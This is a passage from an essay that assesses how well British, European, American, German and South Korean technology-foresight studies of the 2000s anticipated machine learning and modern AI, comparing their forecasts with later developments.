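### What the project led to

The organisers wrote in 2003 that they had not set out to influence funding, but the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity, soon offered to pay for research on cognitive systems if someone matched its contribution. Four research councils joined the trust in inviting proposals that crossed the two disciplines. Foresight counted 15 proposals by December 2004 but did not say how many had won grants.

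Researchers also ran five workshops of their own, with more than 150 scientists and no promise of funding. One group wrote another review, on robotics. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council paid for a network on "memories for life", the first of the grand challenges. Foresight commissioned a study of whether the project had created lasting contacts, and 30 of the 110 people invited to comment responded. The study found three new multidisciplinary networks, but it was too early to know what they would achieve.

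Foresight also took the findings to investors. Representatives of 25 investment companies came to a first event, and six to eight investors attended each of three dinners. The organisers admitted that they had not prepared for success and had no plan or budget for continuing the work. Their account, written six years before DeepMind was founded, does not connect the project with later British AI companies.

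### The British Computer Society debate of February 2005

Forty people, mainly senior computer scientists and neuroscientists, met over dinner in London on 10 February 2005 for the last of three debates linked to the project. BCS (2005), the British Computer Society's summary, records a much gloomier mood than the overview. It reports that neuroscientists had theories of cognition but few facts, so there was "no way of even beginning to transfer human cognition into machines". Computer scientists hoping to copy human memory had asked their colleagues how it worked and learned that nobody knew. The summary suggests that they might start with ants instead.

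These doubts were reasonable objections to copying the brain, but as a forecast for AI they depended on the assumption that engineers had to understand cognition before they could build it. The participants noted that much computing work on cognitive systems had little or nothing to do with biology, though they treated this mainly as an obstacle to collaboration.

Participants also discussed very large neural networks. Most existing networks were small, and a silicon model on the scale of the brain would need about ten square metres of chips. Participants wondered how anyone would configure so many artificial neurons to do a particular job, and some preferred to proceed gradually rather than spend heavily on big machines. Small networks were already configured by training, but this was not yet proven to work for large ones. The summary mentions machine learning by name, but as something neuroscientists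 had borrowed from computer science.

The estimates of brainpower in the debate were also uncertain. The summary gives the brain 10 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹³ connections. That is a hundredth of the number Sharpe used. With the lower figure, and computing power doubling every 18 months to two years, his £1,000 PC would have matched the brain 10 to 13 years earlier, between 2017 and 2020.

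Nobody at the dinner could tell whether machine cognition would take "a decade, a century or a millennium". ChatGPT came out 17 years later, so for conversation, a decade was by far the closest of the three. People still argue over whether chatbots have cognition in the full sense.

### Rights for robots

In December 2006 another part of the government published a far more speculative forecast. The Horizon Scanning Centre had commissioned 246 short papers on developments over the next fifty years, and one of them, *Utopian dream or rise of the machines?*, considered whether robots might claim rights. *UK report says robots will have rights* (Davoudi, 2006) reported that if they won them, states would have to provide income support, housing and possibly "robo-healthcare". The commissioned paper suggested that the change could increase output and prosperity if governments managed it properly.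 The Register (2006) added that robots would get the vote, pay tax and do military service, and reported that sources for the 246 papers included journals, interviews with "leading thinkers" and blogs.

The paper put the issue at least twenty years away and did not estimate how likely such robots were, according to a USA Today article reprinted by Slice of SciFi (2006). AOL News' *The rights of robots* (2007) gave the horizon as 20 to 50 years, or 2026 to 2056. No robot has the rights the paper described, but the period has only just begun, and a forecast with no probability and a thirty-year window is hard to prove wrong. Other papers in the series made forecasts that were easier to test, putting artificial retinas and drugs that greatly lengthen life about a decade away. European regulators approved a retinal implant in 2011, but the drugs don't exist.

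Robotics researchers criticised the paper in April 2007, before a public debate at the Science Museum's Dana Centre in London. Owen Holland of the University of Essex called it poorly informed and sensationalist. Alan Winfield of the University of the West of England thought robot rights distracted from the more urgent question of how far people should trust autonomous machines. Sir David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, had already defended the scans in a statement reproduced in Azara Blog's *More pointless "research" looking into the future* (2006). He said the government was not "in the business of predicting the future" and wanted to explore a wide range of possibilities.

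King's defence has some merit, because the subject no longer looks absurd. In 2025 Anthropic started a research programme on whether its AI models might have interests that deserve moral consideration. But Winfield was right that responsibility for autonomous systems would become a problem first. Sharpe had raised this in 2003, asking who would be responsible when several such systems caused harm together, and what a driving test would mean in a car that drove better than its owner.

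### Did prose reveal the mechanism better than a questionnaire?

The Cognitive Systems project anticipated machine learning in places. Sharpe explained why a machine could learn to drive better than a person, whereas Japan's 2005 information panel did not include learning from data among its topics.

However, Sharpe deserves more of the credit than the panel of specialists. Taylor had started by asking whether computer scientists and brain scientists should work together, and the organisers' main conclusion was that they should. Many of the people answering stood to benefit from grants for such work, and Foresight proudly described the project as "run by the community for the community". This made it unlikely that Tarassenko and Denham's evidence that engineers had succeeded without biology would be presented as the main finding.

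Looking to brain science was reasonable. Layered image-recognition networks are based partly on studies of the visual system from the 1950s and 1960s. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, did a doctorate in neuroscience, and the company's 2015 game-playing program learned partly by replaying stored experiences, a process its creators compared with activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. But engineers could adapt these broad ideas without a detailed theory of cognition.

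The organisers' practical suggestions reflected the brain-science approach. They asked for consideration of expensive equipment such as brain scanners, doctoral students with supervisors from both sides, and fair assessment of joint proposals. The students might well have helped machine learning, but scanners would have done little for the Toronto team, which needed 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics cards.

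Prose also doesn't show how many people agree with it. Sharpe warned that his paper didn't represent a consensus, so we can't tell whether the specialists shared his view of learning or had even thought about it. We would know if the 352 participants had also been asked whether machines would acquire most of their abilities by training on examples.

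## European Union studies: ambient intelligence and the FISTERA project

In 2001 the European Commission published four stories about daily life in 2010, and from 2002 to 2005 it paid for a Delphi survey and a comparison of national foresight studies. It wanted this work to guide its spending on information technology research. The stories and the later project both described a future called ambient intelligence, in which people would live among many small computers that detected what they needed.

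### Four stories about 2010

ISTAG, the Commission's advisory group on information technology, commissioned the stories in May 2000. *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001) describes how 35 experts developed and tested them in two workshops. The experts imagined that furniture, clothes and even paint would contain interconnected computers, which people would control by speaking or gesturing. In *Ambient Intelligence* (2001), Sleep, one of the participants, calls this an elaboration of the American computer scientist Mark Weiser's idea of "ubiquitous computing". The "ubiquitous networking" topics in Japan's 2005 survey and Sharpe's "Ambient Web" in the UK project came from much the same vision.

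The idea also suited European industry. Ten of the 35 experts worked for Philips, Nokia, Ericsson or telephone companies, which stood to sell the devices and the connections. Burgelman, one of the compilers, recalls in *Slow food, slow growth, slow ICT* that policymakers wanted a vision of their own that went beyond the American emphasis on infrastructure. The stories were meant to inform an information technology programme whose budget Times Higher Education (2002) put at €3.6 billion.

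In the stories, Maria flies to Asia on business and walks through immigration without stopping because a device on her wrist handles the checks. Carmen arranges a shared car by voice and uses her fridge to order groceries. Annette and Solomon study the environment in a room that talks to them and plans their day. Dimitrios has a digital double that answers his telephone.

Ducatel and colleagues say that the stories are plausible futures, not predictions. But they set the stories in 2010 and proposed time horizons in which the products would reach the market around then, so it is fair to check the date, though it carries less weight than the median of a hundred experts' answers.

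### Dimitrios and his digital double

Dimitrios, who is 32 and works for a food company, wears a device called a D-Me, or "Digital Me". While he has coffee with his colleagues, it answers his calls in a copy of his voice and in the caller's language. When his wife calls, it first tries to delay her, then determines that the call is urgent enough to interrupt him. Their son needs to learn about everyday life in Egypt for his homework, so the D-Me finds an Egyptian girl his age, and the children talk by video while software translates.

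The table gives dates for the AI functions in this story, based on the same lenient and strict readings as for the Japanese surveys. Timing errors are measured from 2010.

| Function | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding speech in everyday surroundings | 2011: Apple's Siri takes spoken requests on a phone (−1) | 2022: OpenAI's Whisper copes well with accents, noise and many languages (−12) |
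| Speaking in a copy of the owner's voice | 2010: the Scottish company CereProc rebuilds the film critic Roger Ebert's voice from recordings (0) | 2023: ElevenLabs copies a voice from a short recording and makes it speak several languages (−13) |
| Translating a video conversation as it happens | 2014: Skype translates between English and Spanish (−4) | 2016: Skype adds spoken Arabic (−6) |
| Answering calls on the owner's behalf | 2018: Google's Call Screen asks callers what they want (−8) | 2024 at the earliest: Truecaller's assistant answers in a copy of the user's voice (−14 or worse) |
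| Recognising context and judging when to interrupt | 2012: Google Now chooses information by time, place and calendar (−2) | 2024 at the earliest: Apple's phones can hold back messages that don't look urgent (−14 or worse) |

The median timing error is −2 years on the lenient reading and −13 on the strict one. Japan's 2005 survey showed the same pattern. Translation came closest to what the story described. Microsoft introduced Skype's translator with a video call between schoolchildren in Mexico City and Tacoma, Washington.

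The experts themselves doubted the date. Their technical notes on Dimitrios say the D-Me depends on recognising speech and speakers in everyday places, and that such developments "are not expected by 2010". They blamed poor models of spoken language, differences between voices, and background noise. This was a good forecast, but it appears in an annex, on page 36. The main text lists Dimitrios as one of the two stories that could come true sooner, so an official who read only that would have been misled about when to expect it.

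Ducatel and colleagues also identified a problem that Japan's computing panels left out in 2010. They wrote that the key issue for AI was moving from systems confined to one subject to systems that could "operate across domains to very general levels", which is close to a definition of general-purpose AI. They expected dialogue techniques to improve through the gradual spread of methods such as fuzzy matching, which accepts near matches as well as exact ones, rather than through one massive breakthrough.

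### What FISTERA asked

FISTERA, a network of research institutes, began work in September 2002, after the collapse of internet shares had made many people sceptical about information technology. Its funding record, *Foresight on Information Society Technologies in the European Research Area*, lists a duration of three years and funding of €1.5 million. Its first report compared foresight studies from Austria, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Hungary, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, according to Times Higher Education's *Thematic network publishes report on national IST foresight exercises* (2003). The network later looked at other studies, including some from Japan, South Korea, Canada and the United States.

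*Foresight on Information Society Technologies in the European Research Area (FISTERA)* (Compañó, Pascu and colleagues, 2006) reports that the national studies largely agreed about which technologies were coming but differed about which mattered most. Studies from seven countries mentioned intelligent agents. Communications, bandwidth and interfaces between people and machines stood out in most of them. Only three discussed information retrieval, although web search was already making Google a lot of money, some of which it later spent on AI research.

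FISTERA ran its Delphi survey online and in English. The first round was under way in August 2004, according to *FISTERA launches Delphi Survey* (2004), an announcement by ITAS, one of the partner institutes. Compañó and colleagues count 515 participants in one place, 413 of them from the 25 EU countries, and "nearly 600" in another. Miles and Popper, in *Information Society Technologies and Europe's Objectives*, say there were over 500.

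The FISTERA survey examined how information technology could help the EU meet its goal of becoming the world's most competitive knowledge economy by 2010. Respondents chose which of twelve areas of use would contribute most to jobs, wealth, competitiveness, social cohesion, social inclusion and the environment. Unlike respondents to the Japanese surveys, they were not asked when anything would happen.

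Education and learning ranked first by a wide margin, with a weighted score of 1,489, followed by government (623), health (593), work organisation (590) and management (492). Education came first for all six goals, even the environment, so the result looks more like a vote for education in general than a judgement about what computers could do for it.

In the winning category, "learning" means learning by people. The survey fails on coverage because its list consisted of uses rather than technologies. None of the twelve areas was AI, and a respondent who expected learning software to change all twelve could not say so in this question.

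Respondents did better when FISTERA asked what research needed to achieve, without asking how. The two most popular answers were more user-friendly systems and better security for transactions and personal information. Chatbots let people ask a computer for what they want in ordinary language, which is probably the largest gain in user-friendliness since the survey.

### Lizards by 2010 and mice by 2020

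FISTERA's dates for AI came from a separate database of about 200 technologies. Experts linked each technology to the functions it made possible, and the functions to services and places, for 2004, 2010 and 2020. AI shared an entry with artificial life, robots and "smart applications". According to this entry, progress in processing, sensors, storage and "knowledge coding" would give machines an "operational intelligence" comparable to a lizard's by 2010 and a mouse's by 2020.

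The roboticist Hans Moravec had published the same animals and dates in the late 1990s, followed by monkeys in 2030 and humans in 2040, so FISTERA may have borrowed them. These forecasts are very hard to score because they assume that machines will acquire abilities in roughly the order that evolution produced them, with language near the end. Machines did not follow that order. In 2020 GPT-3 could write passable newspaper articles, although no robot could find food, escape a cat and raise young in an unfamiliar building, as a mouse can.

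The network also searched the database for "attractors", technologies whose progress would speed up many others. An algorithm looked for technologies whose links to the rest multiplied and formed clusters between 2004 and 2020. It found seven: batteries, bandwidth, storage, embedded systems (computers built into other objects), radio transmission, information semantics, and very small operating systems for networked devices. AI was not among them, although machine learning has since sped up progress in many other technologies. Compañó and colleagues warned that the results depended on the database's design and the quality of the data entered. If nobody had entered machine learning's links to other technologies, the algorithm couldn't find them.

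Machine learning appears in their report mostly in a passage about another group's count of scientific publications. That group looked for subjects where information technology overlapped with research on the mind. Learning techniques, including machine learning, were one of the five most active areas, and neural networks were listed under another. Both also appeared in the overlap between computing and biology. The publication count therefore identified a field that the Delphi questionnaire did not cover.

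Compañó and colleagues used the count to support one of their four technology priorities, "converging applications", the combination of computing with nanotechnology, biotechnology and cognitive science. Their main examples were medical, such as ear and eye implants. They mentioned that researchers were using machine learning to interpret brain scans, but did not suggest that computers might use it to understand speech or translate.

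### Many small devices or a few large models

While Dimitrios's D-Me is dealing with his wife, it picks up a message from a device worn by an old man who is in a nearby metro station and has left his medicine at home. Dimitrios takes the same drug, so his D-Me sends the other device a list of pharmacies and alternative drugs without revealing who he is. Today the old man would ask a search engine or a chatbot and get an answer from a data centre, so he wouldn't need a stranger with the same illness to be within range.

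Both exercises assumed that intelligence would come from many devices exchanging messages and using knowledge that people had organised for them. Software agents would bargain with each other over prices, privacy and bandwidth. Engineers would write ontologies, formal vocabularies that define how concepts relate, and would attach machine-readable labels to goods and web pages. Ducatel and colleagues imagined that a standard language for agents, introduced in 2004, would set off a start-up boom that the United States would win.

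The ISTAG experts were right about the country, but they had expected a standard to come first and make AI agents possible. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to data and tools, came only in November 2024, two years after ChatGPT. Companies needed it because they already had models that could follow instructions.

The abilities in Dimitrios's story came from training large models centrally. Speech recognition shows why this worked better. Suppose his D-Me had recorded everything he heard for sixteen hours a day during the two years he had owned it:

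16 hours × 730 days = 11,680 hours

OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper on about 58 times as much audio, 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings from the web with a very wide variety of speakers. A device that learns only from its owner can learn that he dislikes interruptions, but it won't be exposed to enough accents to recognise what every caller says. Companies that ran services for millions of people could collect the recordings needed. From 2007 to 2010, Google offered Americans a free telephone directory service, partly to gather speech for training its recognisers.

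The experts did anticipate parts of this. Ducatel and colleagues describe the D-Me as a learning device that shares some of its data with others. Maria's wrist device relies on the network for processing power, as phones now do for chatbots. The passage closest to machine learning, in the notes on Annette and Solomon, describes a room that bases its feedback on recordings of what past and present students have done, and explicitly not on rules. The stories were partly right about the mechanism, and did better on this than Japan's 2005 information panel.

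FISTERA came close to anticipating machine learning in a different way. Compañó and colleagues foresaw that ordinary people would produce most of the world's content, that there would be far too much of it, and that "Google-like companies" were best placed to profit. They treated the excess of text and pictures as a problem of finding the right item and presenting it well. They don't seem to have considered that software could learn to write by training on that text.

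The ambient intelligence vision was a fairly good guide to where people would use AI, but a poor guide to where AI would get its abilities. Billions of people carry a phone full of sensors, and phones supplied many of the photographs and recordings used to train AI models. Since 2017 Google has also trained keyboard software on users' phones. The phones send back adjustments to the model but not the typed text, and a central server combines the adjustments into one model. Small models can now run on a phone without a connection, but a company has usually trained them in a data centre first.

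The *AmI Innovation Narrative*, a later history, reports that the intelligence in ambient intelligence had not matured by 2010. According to a review from that year, which it quotes, researchers were still building the basic systems, often from scratch, when they should have been adding to a shared body of solved problems.

The two exercises weren't independent, so their agreement is weak evidence that the assumption was reasonable. Burgelman helped to write both reports, and two of the ISTAG experts, Ian Miles and Roberto Saracco, contributed to the stories and then co-wrote FISTERA's findings. The assumption also matched Europe's strengths. Compañó and colleagues found that communications made up nearly half of Europe's information technology patents in 1997, compared with 32% in the United States, and that processing was Europe's main weakness. A future of connected devices would have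 favoured Nokia and Ericsson, whereas training large models favoured companies with data centres and advanced processors, most of them American.

### Inclusion, work and privacy

The ISTAG experts worried that only some people would be able to afford ambient intelligence. In their scenario, Maria travels between "oases" such as airports and new hotels, where someone has paid to install the equipment, and credit ratings or spending power might decide who gets in. Da Costa and Punie, in *Ambient Intelligence in Everyday Life*, warned that the technology could become another source of exclusion. In FISTERA's survey, reducing the digital divide was one of the two most urgent actions for the EU, together with social and institutional innovation.

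Access to AI turned out to be cheaper than this. OpenAI offered ChatGPT free from launch to anyone with a browser in the countries it served, and using it required no new wiring in buildings. Ducatel and colleagues made a better forecast about people who refuse the technology or can't use it. They expected these people to have fewer and fewer choices as services stopped paying for alternative means of access. In 2022 more than 600,000 people in Spain signed a retired doctor's petition asking banks to keep serving older customers in person.

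Both groups expected technology to support people at work more than replace them. Ducatel and colleagues wanted factories designed around human workers instead of "peopleless" ones, and thought jobs would demand more skill in dealing with people and handling information. Maria uses an agent to adapt the colours and language of a sales presentation to local taste, which a chatbot can now do, but she writes the presentation herself.

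FISTERA's experts wrote a "success scenario" for 2015, the best future they found believable. Even there, relations between employers and staff got worse, work spread into private life, and higher productivity meant that companies needed fewer employees. The last point was wrong, as a slightly larger share of working-age Europeans had jobs in 2015 than in 2005. The experts also expected shortages of people with computing skills, and did not consider that software might do much of the programming. Neither exercise discussed machines that draft legal documents, write code or produce illustrations, so both missed the effects on the professionals who do this work.

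Both groups took privacy seriously. Dimitrios can set three levels of privacy for his data, and Maria sometimes switches her device off and "goes naked". The ISTAG experts insisted that ordinary people should always have an off switch within reach. They also listed false identities among the dangers of the D-Me, years before criminals began using copied voices to ask people's relatives for money. Dimitrios's wife hates the device, and her reaction anticipated the criticism Google received in 2018, when it demonstrated a program that telephoned a restaurant and a hair salon. Critics objected that the program didn't say it was a machine, and Google promised that it would.

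In its database entry on identifying people, for example by their faces, FISTERA forecast that privacy might be an obstacle until 2010 but that the problem "should dissolve" in the following decade as culture changed. Privacy instead became a greater obstacle. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, strictly limited the use of biometric data. Facebook shut down its face recognition system in 2021 after years of complaints and lawsuits. Since February 2025 the EU has banned companies from building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet.

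The experts thought of privacy as control over devices that were watching someone at the time. Central training creates a problem that an off switch doesn't solve, because a model can learn from text and photographs that people posted years earlier, even if they have never used the model. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal information to train ChatGPT. The service returned about a month later, after OpenAI gave people in Europe a way to object to the use of their data for training.

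## Exercises in the United States, Germany and South Korea

Japan's panels and the European Commission's advisers mostly left machine learning out or treated it as part of something else. Exercises in other countries help show whether this was a local habit. Two American studies for the intelligence services produced lists of six and sixteen priorities, neither of which had a separate entry for machine learning. The German research ministry grouped its priorities into broad fields. South Korea published a list of 652 topics, which came surprisingly close to describing a modern chatbot.

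### Six technologies out of 102

The US National Intelligence Council writes long-range assessments for the government. While preparing one on the world in 2025, it asked a consultancy, SRI Consulting Business Intelligence, to pick six civilian technologies that could be disruptive by then. The council published the results as *Disruptive Civil Technologies* (2008). The report called a technology disruptive if it could noticeably strengthen or weaken American power, even temporarily, in geopolitics, the military, the economy or social cohesion.

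The consultancy did not run a Delphi survey. Its own analysts, in California and England, gathered ideas from their existing research and from online discussion, and grouped the ones that seemed to belong together. They described how each technology might cause disruption, screened the candidates against the council's criteria, chose the most critical and wrote a profile of each. This took them from 102 candidates to six:

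- biogerontechnology, meaning treatments for ageing itself
- energy storage materials
- biofuels and bio-based chemicals
- clean coal
- service robots, which work in places such as homes, hospitals and battlefields
- the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with a network connection

Energy storage was a good choice, since a battery pack for an electric car cost about 90% less in 2023 than in 2008. Connected objects also spread, and the analysts' warning that malicious software would infect them came true in 2016, when the Mirai program took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers. But clean coal and treatments for ageing had had little effect on American power by 2025. AI fits the council's definition much better than either. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, largely because it regards AI as a source of military strength.

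### AI as the missing part of a robot

AI appears mainly in the profile of service robots. The analysts expected robots' sensors, motors and power systems to be ready by 2025, but thought "truly intelligent robots" unlikely by then, "the key barrier being AI". They also thought robots wouldn't transform geopolitics without a massive advance in AI.

These forecasts were largely accurate about robots, since no robot of 2025 could run a household. But the analysts considered a massive advance in AI only for its effect on robots. The advance came first in software that translates, writes and programs, which doesn't need motors or a battery.

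One of the analysts' four scenarios for 2025 nearly separates progress in AI from progress in robotics. In "Lost Patience", AI makes major progress, but too late to keep companies and governments interested in robots, so the progress goes into other products, especially vehicles and consumer electronics. This fairly describes the early 2020s, when phones could transcribe speech and Waymo's cars could drive themselves, but household robots were still mostly vacuum cleaners. Investors did not lose patience with robots, however, and put billions of dollars into humanoid ones in 2025. The analysts worked out opportunities and threats for the United States only in the two most extreme scenarios, so "Lost Patience", the most useful of the four, got a single paragraph.

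In the most pessimistic scenario, Chinese competition forces iRobot, the American maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, to sell its household business in 2015. iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025 and agreed to a takeover by its Chinese manufacturer. If read as a forecast, the scenario was ten years too early (−10), but it was unusually specific.

Because the discussion focused on robots, the analysts worried about low-paid service workers and, in the most advanced scenario, factory workers. They would have had more reason to ask about translators, programmers and lawyers if they had been discussing software that learns.

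They also gave officials ten developments to watch, including robotics investment, technical standards, Chinese-built robots and the first toy robot to do something useful at home. None of the ten measured how well software recognised speech or pictures. An official following the list in 2012 would have had no reason to notice the Toronto team's ImageNet result, although that result bore directly on the "key barrier".

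### The same software in a second profile

The Internet of Things profile also mentions similar software. The last item on its watch list is progress in software that acts on people's behalf and software that interprets data from many sensors. The first is close to what companies now sell as AI agents, and much of the second now uses machine learning. At least two of the six technologies therefore depended on better AI, but the analysts discussed AI separately in each profile.

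In the most optimistic scenario for connected objects, shoppers in 2017 routinely walk out of shops without stopping to pay. The analysts expected radio tags on individual products to be important in making this possible. The first well-known shop of this kind, which Amazon opened to the public in January 2018, instead recognised products with cameras, shelf sensors and trained software. The scenario also overestimated how far the idea would spread. The method remained rare, and in 2024 Amazon began removing it from its larger American grocery shops.

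The National Intelligence Council published its screening criteria but not the names of the 96 technologies that failed. AI may have been one of them, rejected while clean coal was selected. The analysts may instead have merged it with robotics earlier, when they grouped related ideas, because the two fit naturally together. The second explanation fits the robot profile better, because the analysts clearly knew that AI mattered and urged American researchers to keep working on it so as not to fall behind Japan and South Korea.

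### Five American lists compared

Engel put five lists of important technologies side by side in a set of slides, *Turning Lists into Capabilities*. Engel was a retired Air Force general and the council's deputy officer for science and technology.

| List | Entries shown | Nearest to AI |
|---|---|---|
| CIA panel of experts, 2001 | 11 | Image understanding; efficient software development |
| RAND, 2006 | 8 | Ubiquitous access to information |
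| A committee on scientific and technical intelligence | 5 | Understanding and modelling the brain |
| SRI Consulting, an early version of the six | 6 | Personal robots |
| Engel's own office | 4 groups | Pervasive sensors |

The oldest of the five lists did best, and it is the only one that includes image understanding. In November 2001 a CIA panel looking ahead to 2015 put image understanding in its top tier of six "high impact" technologies, alongside gene therapy and wireless communications. Microsoft's ImageNet result came in 2015, so the panel picked the right capability, rated it highly and chose a sensible horizon. Engel's slide explains image understanding as "automatic target recognition", so the panel was probably thinking mainly of targets such as tanks and aircraft. The technology may have made the list because it had a definite military use.

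The RAND entries come from *The Global Technology Revolution 2020, In-Depth Analyses* (Silberglitt, Anton and colleagues, 2006), a larger study of 16 applications of technology and of how well 29 countries could acquire and use them. According to RAND (2006), the National Intelligence Council paid for this work too, which ran from June 2004 to August 2005. RAND described the results as "foresights (not predictions or forecasts)", a distinction foresight practitioners often draw.

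Engel selected eight of the applications under the heading of feasibility: hybrid vehicles, rapid biological tests, rural wireless networks, targeted drug delivery, access to information anywhere, radio tags, better diagnosis and surgery, and quantum cryptography. AI now contributes to several of these, especially diagnosis. But the study's question was about applications that a country could acquire and use. Machine learning is a way of making applications, so even someone who expected a great deal from it would have found it an awkward answer.

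The list from Engel's office has a similar gap. Its information group includes internet connections, radio tags, sensors, wearable computers and quantum cryptography. Most of these technologies collect, carry or protect data. The group doesn't include software that would learn from the data, although the sensors' output would eventually need to be processed.

Engel also sketched a future in which manual work moves onto the internet. People anywhere would operate robots that cook, clean and guard buildings, and local labour markets would collapse. The idea is clever because a person controls the robot, doing what AI could not yet do. It had a small revival in October 2025, when the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid household robot that a remote worker can guide through chores it hasn't learned. Local labour markets did not collapse, and the worry about AI shifted to office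 work.

### A German field for people and machines

From September 2007 to July 2009, two Fraunhofer research institutes ran a foresight process for Germany's research ministry. According to Fraunhofer ISI's *Foresight-Prozess*, they wanted to identify research topics that would matter in the long term and to learn which of them suited Germany's existing competences. They chose topics within individual established fields, such as water infrastructure and the study of complex systems, and also proposed new fields that cut across the established ones. The first new field listed in Fraunhofer ISI's *BMBF Foresight Process* (2009) is "Human-Technology Cooperation".

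This heading suits machine learning better than "service robots" does, because software can cooperate with a person without having a body. It would cover a speech recogniser, a tutoring program and a factory robot. But it describes how people relate to machines, not how the machines get their abilities. It also doesn't suit some important uses of machine learning well, such as predicting protein shapes, where the software doesn't have to cooperate with anyone in particular.

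The test of national competence is sensible for a ministry that wants results from its money, but it favours subjects in which the country is already strong. Germany's carmakers and machine builders had obvious uses for machines that work beside people. The test gives less support to a method whose main users might turn out to be foreign internet companies.

### South Korea's 652 topics

South Korea ran its first national survey in 1994 and modelled it on Japan's. The 2004 survey was the first to start from society's needs. Its organisers derived those needs from worldwide trends, so they had to add an analysis of Korea's own situation when they revised it three years later.

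South Korea's fourth survey took place in 2010 and 2011. *제4회 과학기술예측조사* (2012), published by KISTEP, the state institute that ran the survey, describes the procedure. A committee identified 25 social trends, such as ageing and the growth of cities, and worked out what people would need as a result. Panels in eight fields then listed technologies that could help meet those needs, and added others that they expected to emerge from research regardless of social need. Of the resulting 652 topics, 601 came from social needs and 51 from research alone. The organisers then put the topics to 68,991 experts in a two-round Delphi survey.

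The Korean panels received the topics of Japan's 2010 survey as reference material, so their survey isn't a fully independent check on Japan's. They could also draw on Korean surveys, patents, research papers, novels and films. Experts who had checked the 1994 and 1999 forecasts complained that vague wording made them hard to judge, so the organisers asked for numbers where possible. The panels wrote more precise topics, including a passenger aircraft for at least 1,000 people and concrete that lasts 150 years.

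Information, electronics and communications had 55 topics, the fewest of any field, compared with 95 for agriculture, forestry and fisheries. By the test applied to Japan's surveys, about nine of the 55 (16%) count as AI, a smaller share than in Japan's information panels of 2005 and 2010.

Three of the 652 topics use the Korean term for artificial intelligence, and none of the three is in the information field. They are a robot that farms, a robot that works on building sites and an "artificial intelligence eye" in the medical field. The panels linked all three to low birth rates and ageing. (A search for the English letters "AI" is worse than useless here, since it finds a topic on breeding animals that resist avian influenza.)

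The list gives no forecast years for individual topics, but it includes only technologies that the panels expected to become reality by 2035.

| Topic | Field | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation and dialogue, at least 90% accurate, based on statistics and on language models built from vast collections of text or speech | Information | 2023: ChatGPT can hold spoken conversations and translate between many languages |
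| Speech recognition for any speaker, at least 95% accurate | Information | 2017: Google's recogniser gets about 95% of English words right |
| An intelligent computer that uses fuzzy inference and neural networks | Information | Neural networks dominate AI; fuzzy inference has a small role |
| A car that recognises its surroundings and drives safely to its destination | Machinery | 2020: Waymo opens driverless taxis to the public in Phoenix |
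| A factory robot that understands workers' ordinary speech and gestures and avoids collisions | Machinery | 2025: Google DeepMind demonstrates robots that follow everyday spoken instructions |
| An AI robot that farms | Agriculture | 2022: John Deere announces a tractor that tills fields without a driver |

All six had come true, at least partly, nine years before the deadline. But a deadline more than twenty years away is easy to meet, and it doesn't show whether the experts expected a technology in 2015 or 2034. The numbers in the topics are also less informative than they seem. "95% accurate" means little without a specified vocabulary and recording, since programs in the 1990s could recognise single spoken digits from any speaker more accurately than that. For interpretation, it is unclear what "90% accurate" measures.

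### The topic that nearly described a chatbot

The interpretation topic is more interesting for its mechanism, in which language models are built from huge collections of language and used for interpretation and dialogue. Japan's 2010 panel had described a similar store of text but expected people to use it only for interpretation. The Korean panel added dialogue, which made its topic the best short description of a modern chatbot in any of these surveys.

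The panel deserves only moderate credit for foresight, though, because it was extending a method that worked. Google's translation service already used it, and in January 2011 Google released an experimental phone feature that interpreted short spoken exchanges between English and Spanish. The panel didn't suggest that a model built this way might also write programs or pass exams.

The topic on fuzzy inference and neural networks includes the right technique, neural networks, but specifies no use for them beyond making a computer "intelligent". Fuzzy inference, which reasons with degrees of truth instead of a plain yes or no, had been popular in Japanese and Korean household appliances around 1990. Its pairing with neural networks suggests an idea left over from that period more than an early report of the deep learning revival.

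The list also contains competitors to machine learning, and each has one entry, as the language models do. One topic in the information field is the automatic construction of a Korean ontology, a type of formal vocabulary. The European studies had expressed the hope that such vocabularies would make software intelligent. The medical topics include a computer made from DNA and proteins and another built from chips that imitate nerve cells.

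KISTEP scattered the AI topics further by grouping them under social trends. It listed language interpretation under the integration of world markets, the movement of workers and the growth of a multicultural society. Self-driving cars came under the growth of cities. A household robot with two legs and five-fingered hands appeared under ageing, changing families and the rising status of women. As in Japan's surveys, the grouping made it hard to see that the topics shared a method.

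Such a list can be regrouped afterwards. Yi (2013), in *HCI in S&T Foresight by Korean Government*, identified 40 of the 652 technologies as concerning human-computer interaction, regardless of where the panels had placed them. A similar selection for learning from data would have brought together technologies for speech, interpretation, driving and farming.

### Short lists and long lists

A short list forces its makers to choose, which is what a busy minister wants. It is also what makes the format bad at spotting a general method. Suppose there are ten candidate products, each worth one point, and that software that learns from data accounts for a quarter of the value of eight of them:

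8 × 0.25 = 2 points

The software is then worth twice as much as any product. But if the candidates are all products, nobody can vote for the software, and it will appear only as a component in the description of the winner. Roughly this happened with service robots, where the analysts identified AI as the factor holding robots back but listed robots as the candidate instead of AI.

The Korean panels didn't face this choice because their list was long enough to include language models without dropping the sea-floor mining machines. But only two topics, 0.3% of the list, name language models or neural networks, and their wording doesn't set them apart from the DNA computer. The Delphi ratings don't help distinguish them either, because each rating applies to a single topic.

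The short format loses more because its omissions are harder to recover. A reader in 2012 could have searched the Korean list for everything that depended on training, as Yi did for human-computer interaction, but the American list left out the 96 technologies its analysts had rejected. Engel complained of a related problem, that "by and large, the processes give you lists" and nobody knew what to do with them.

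Format is only part of the explanation. The CIA's 2001 list had only eleven entries but included image understanding, so a short list can cover an AI capability when somebody has a use for it. Some of the Korean panels' advantage may have come from working about three years after the American analysts, by which time anyone with a suitable phone could try automatic interpretation.

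## What AI researchers themselves forecast, 2006–2013

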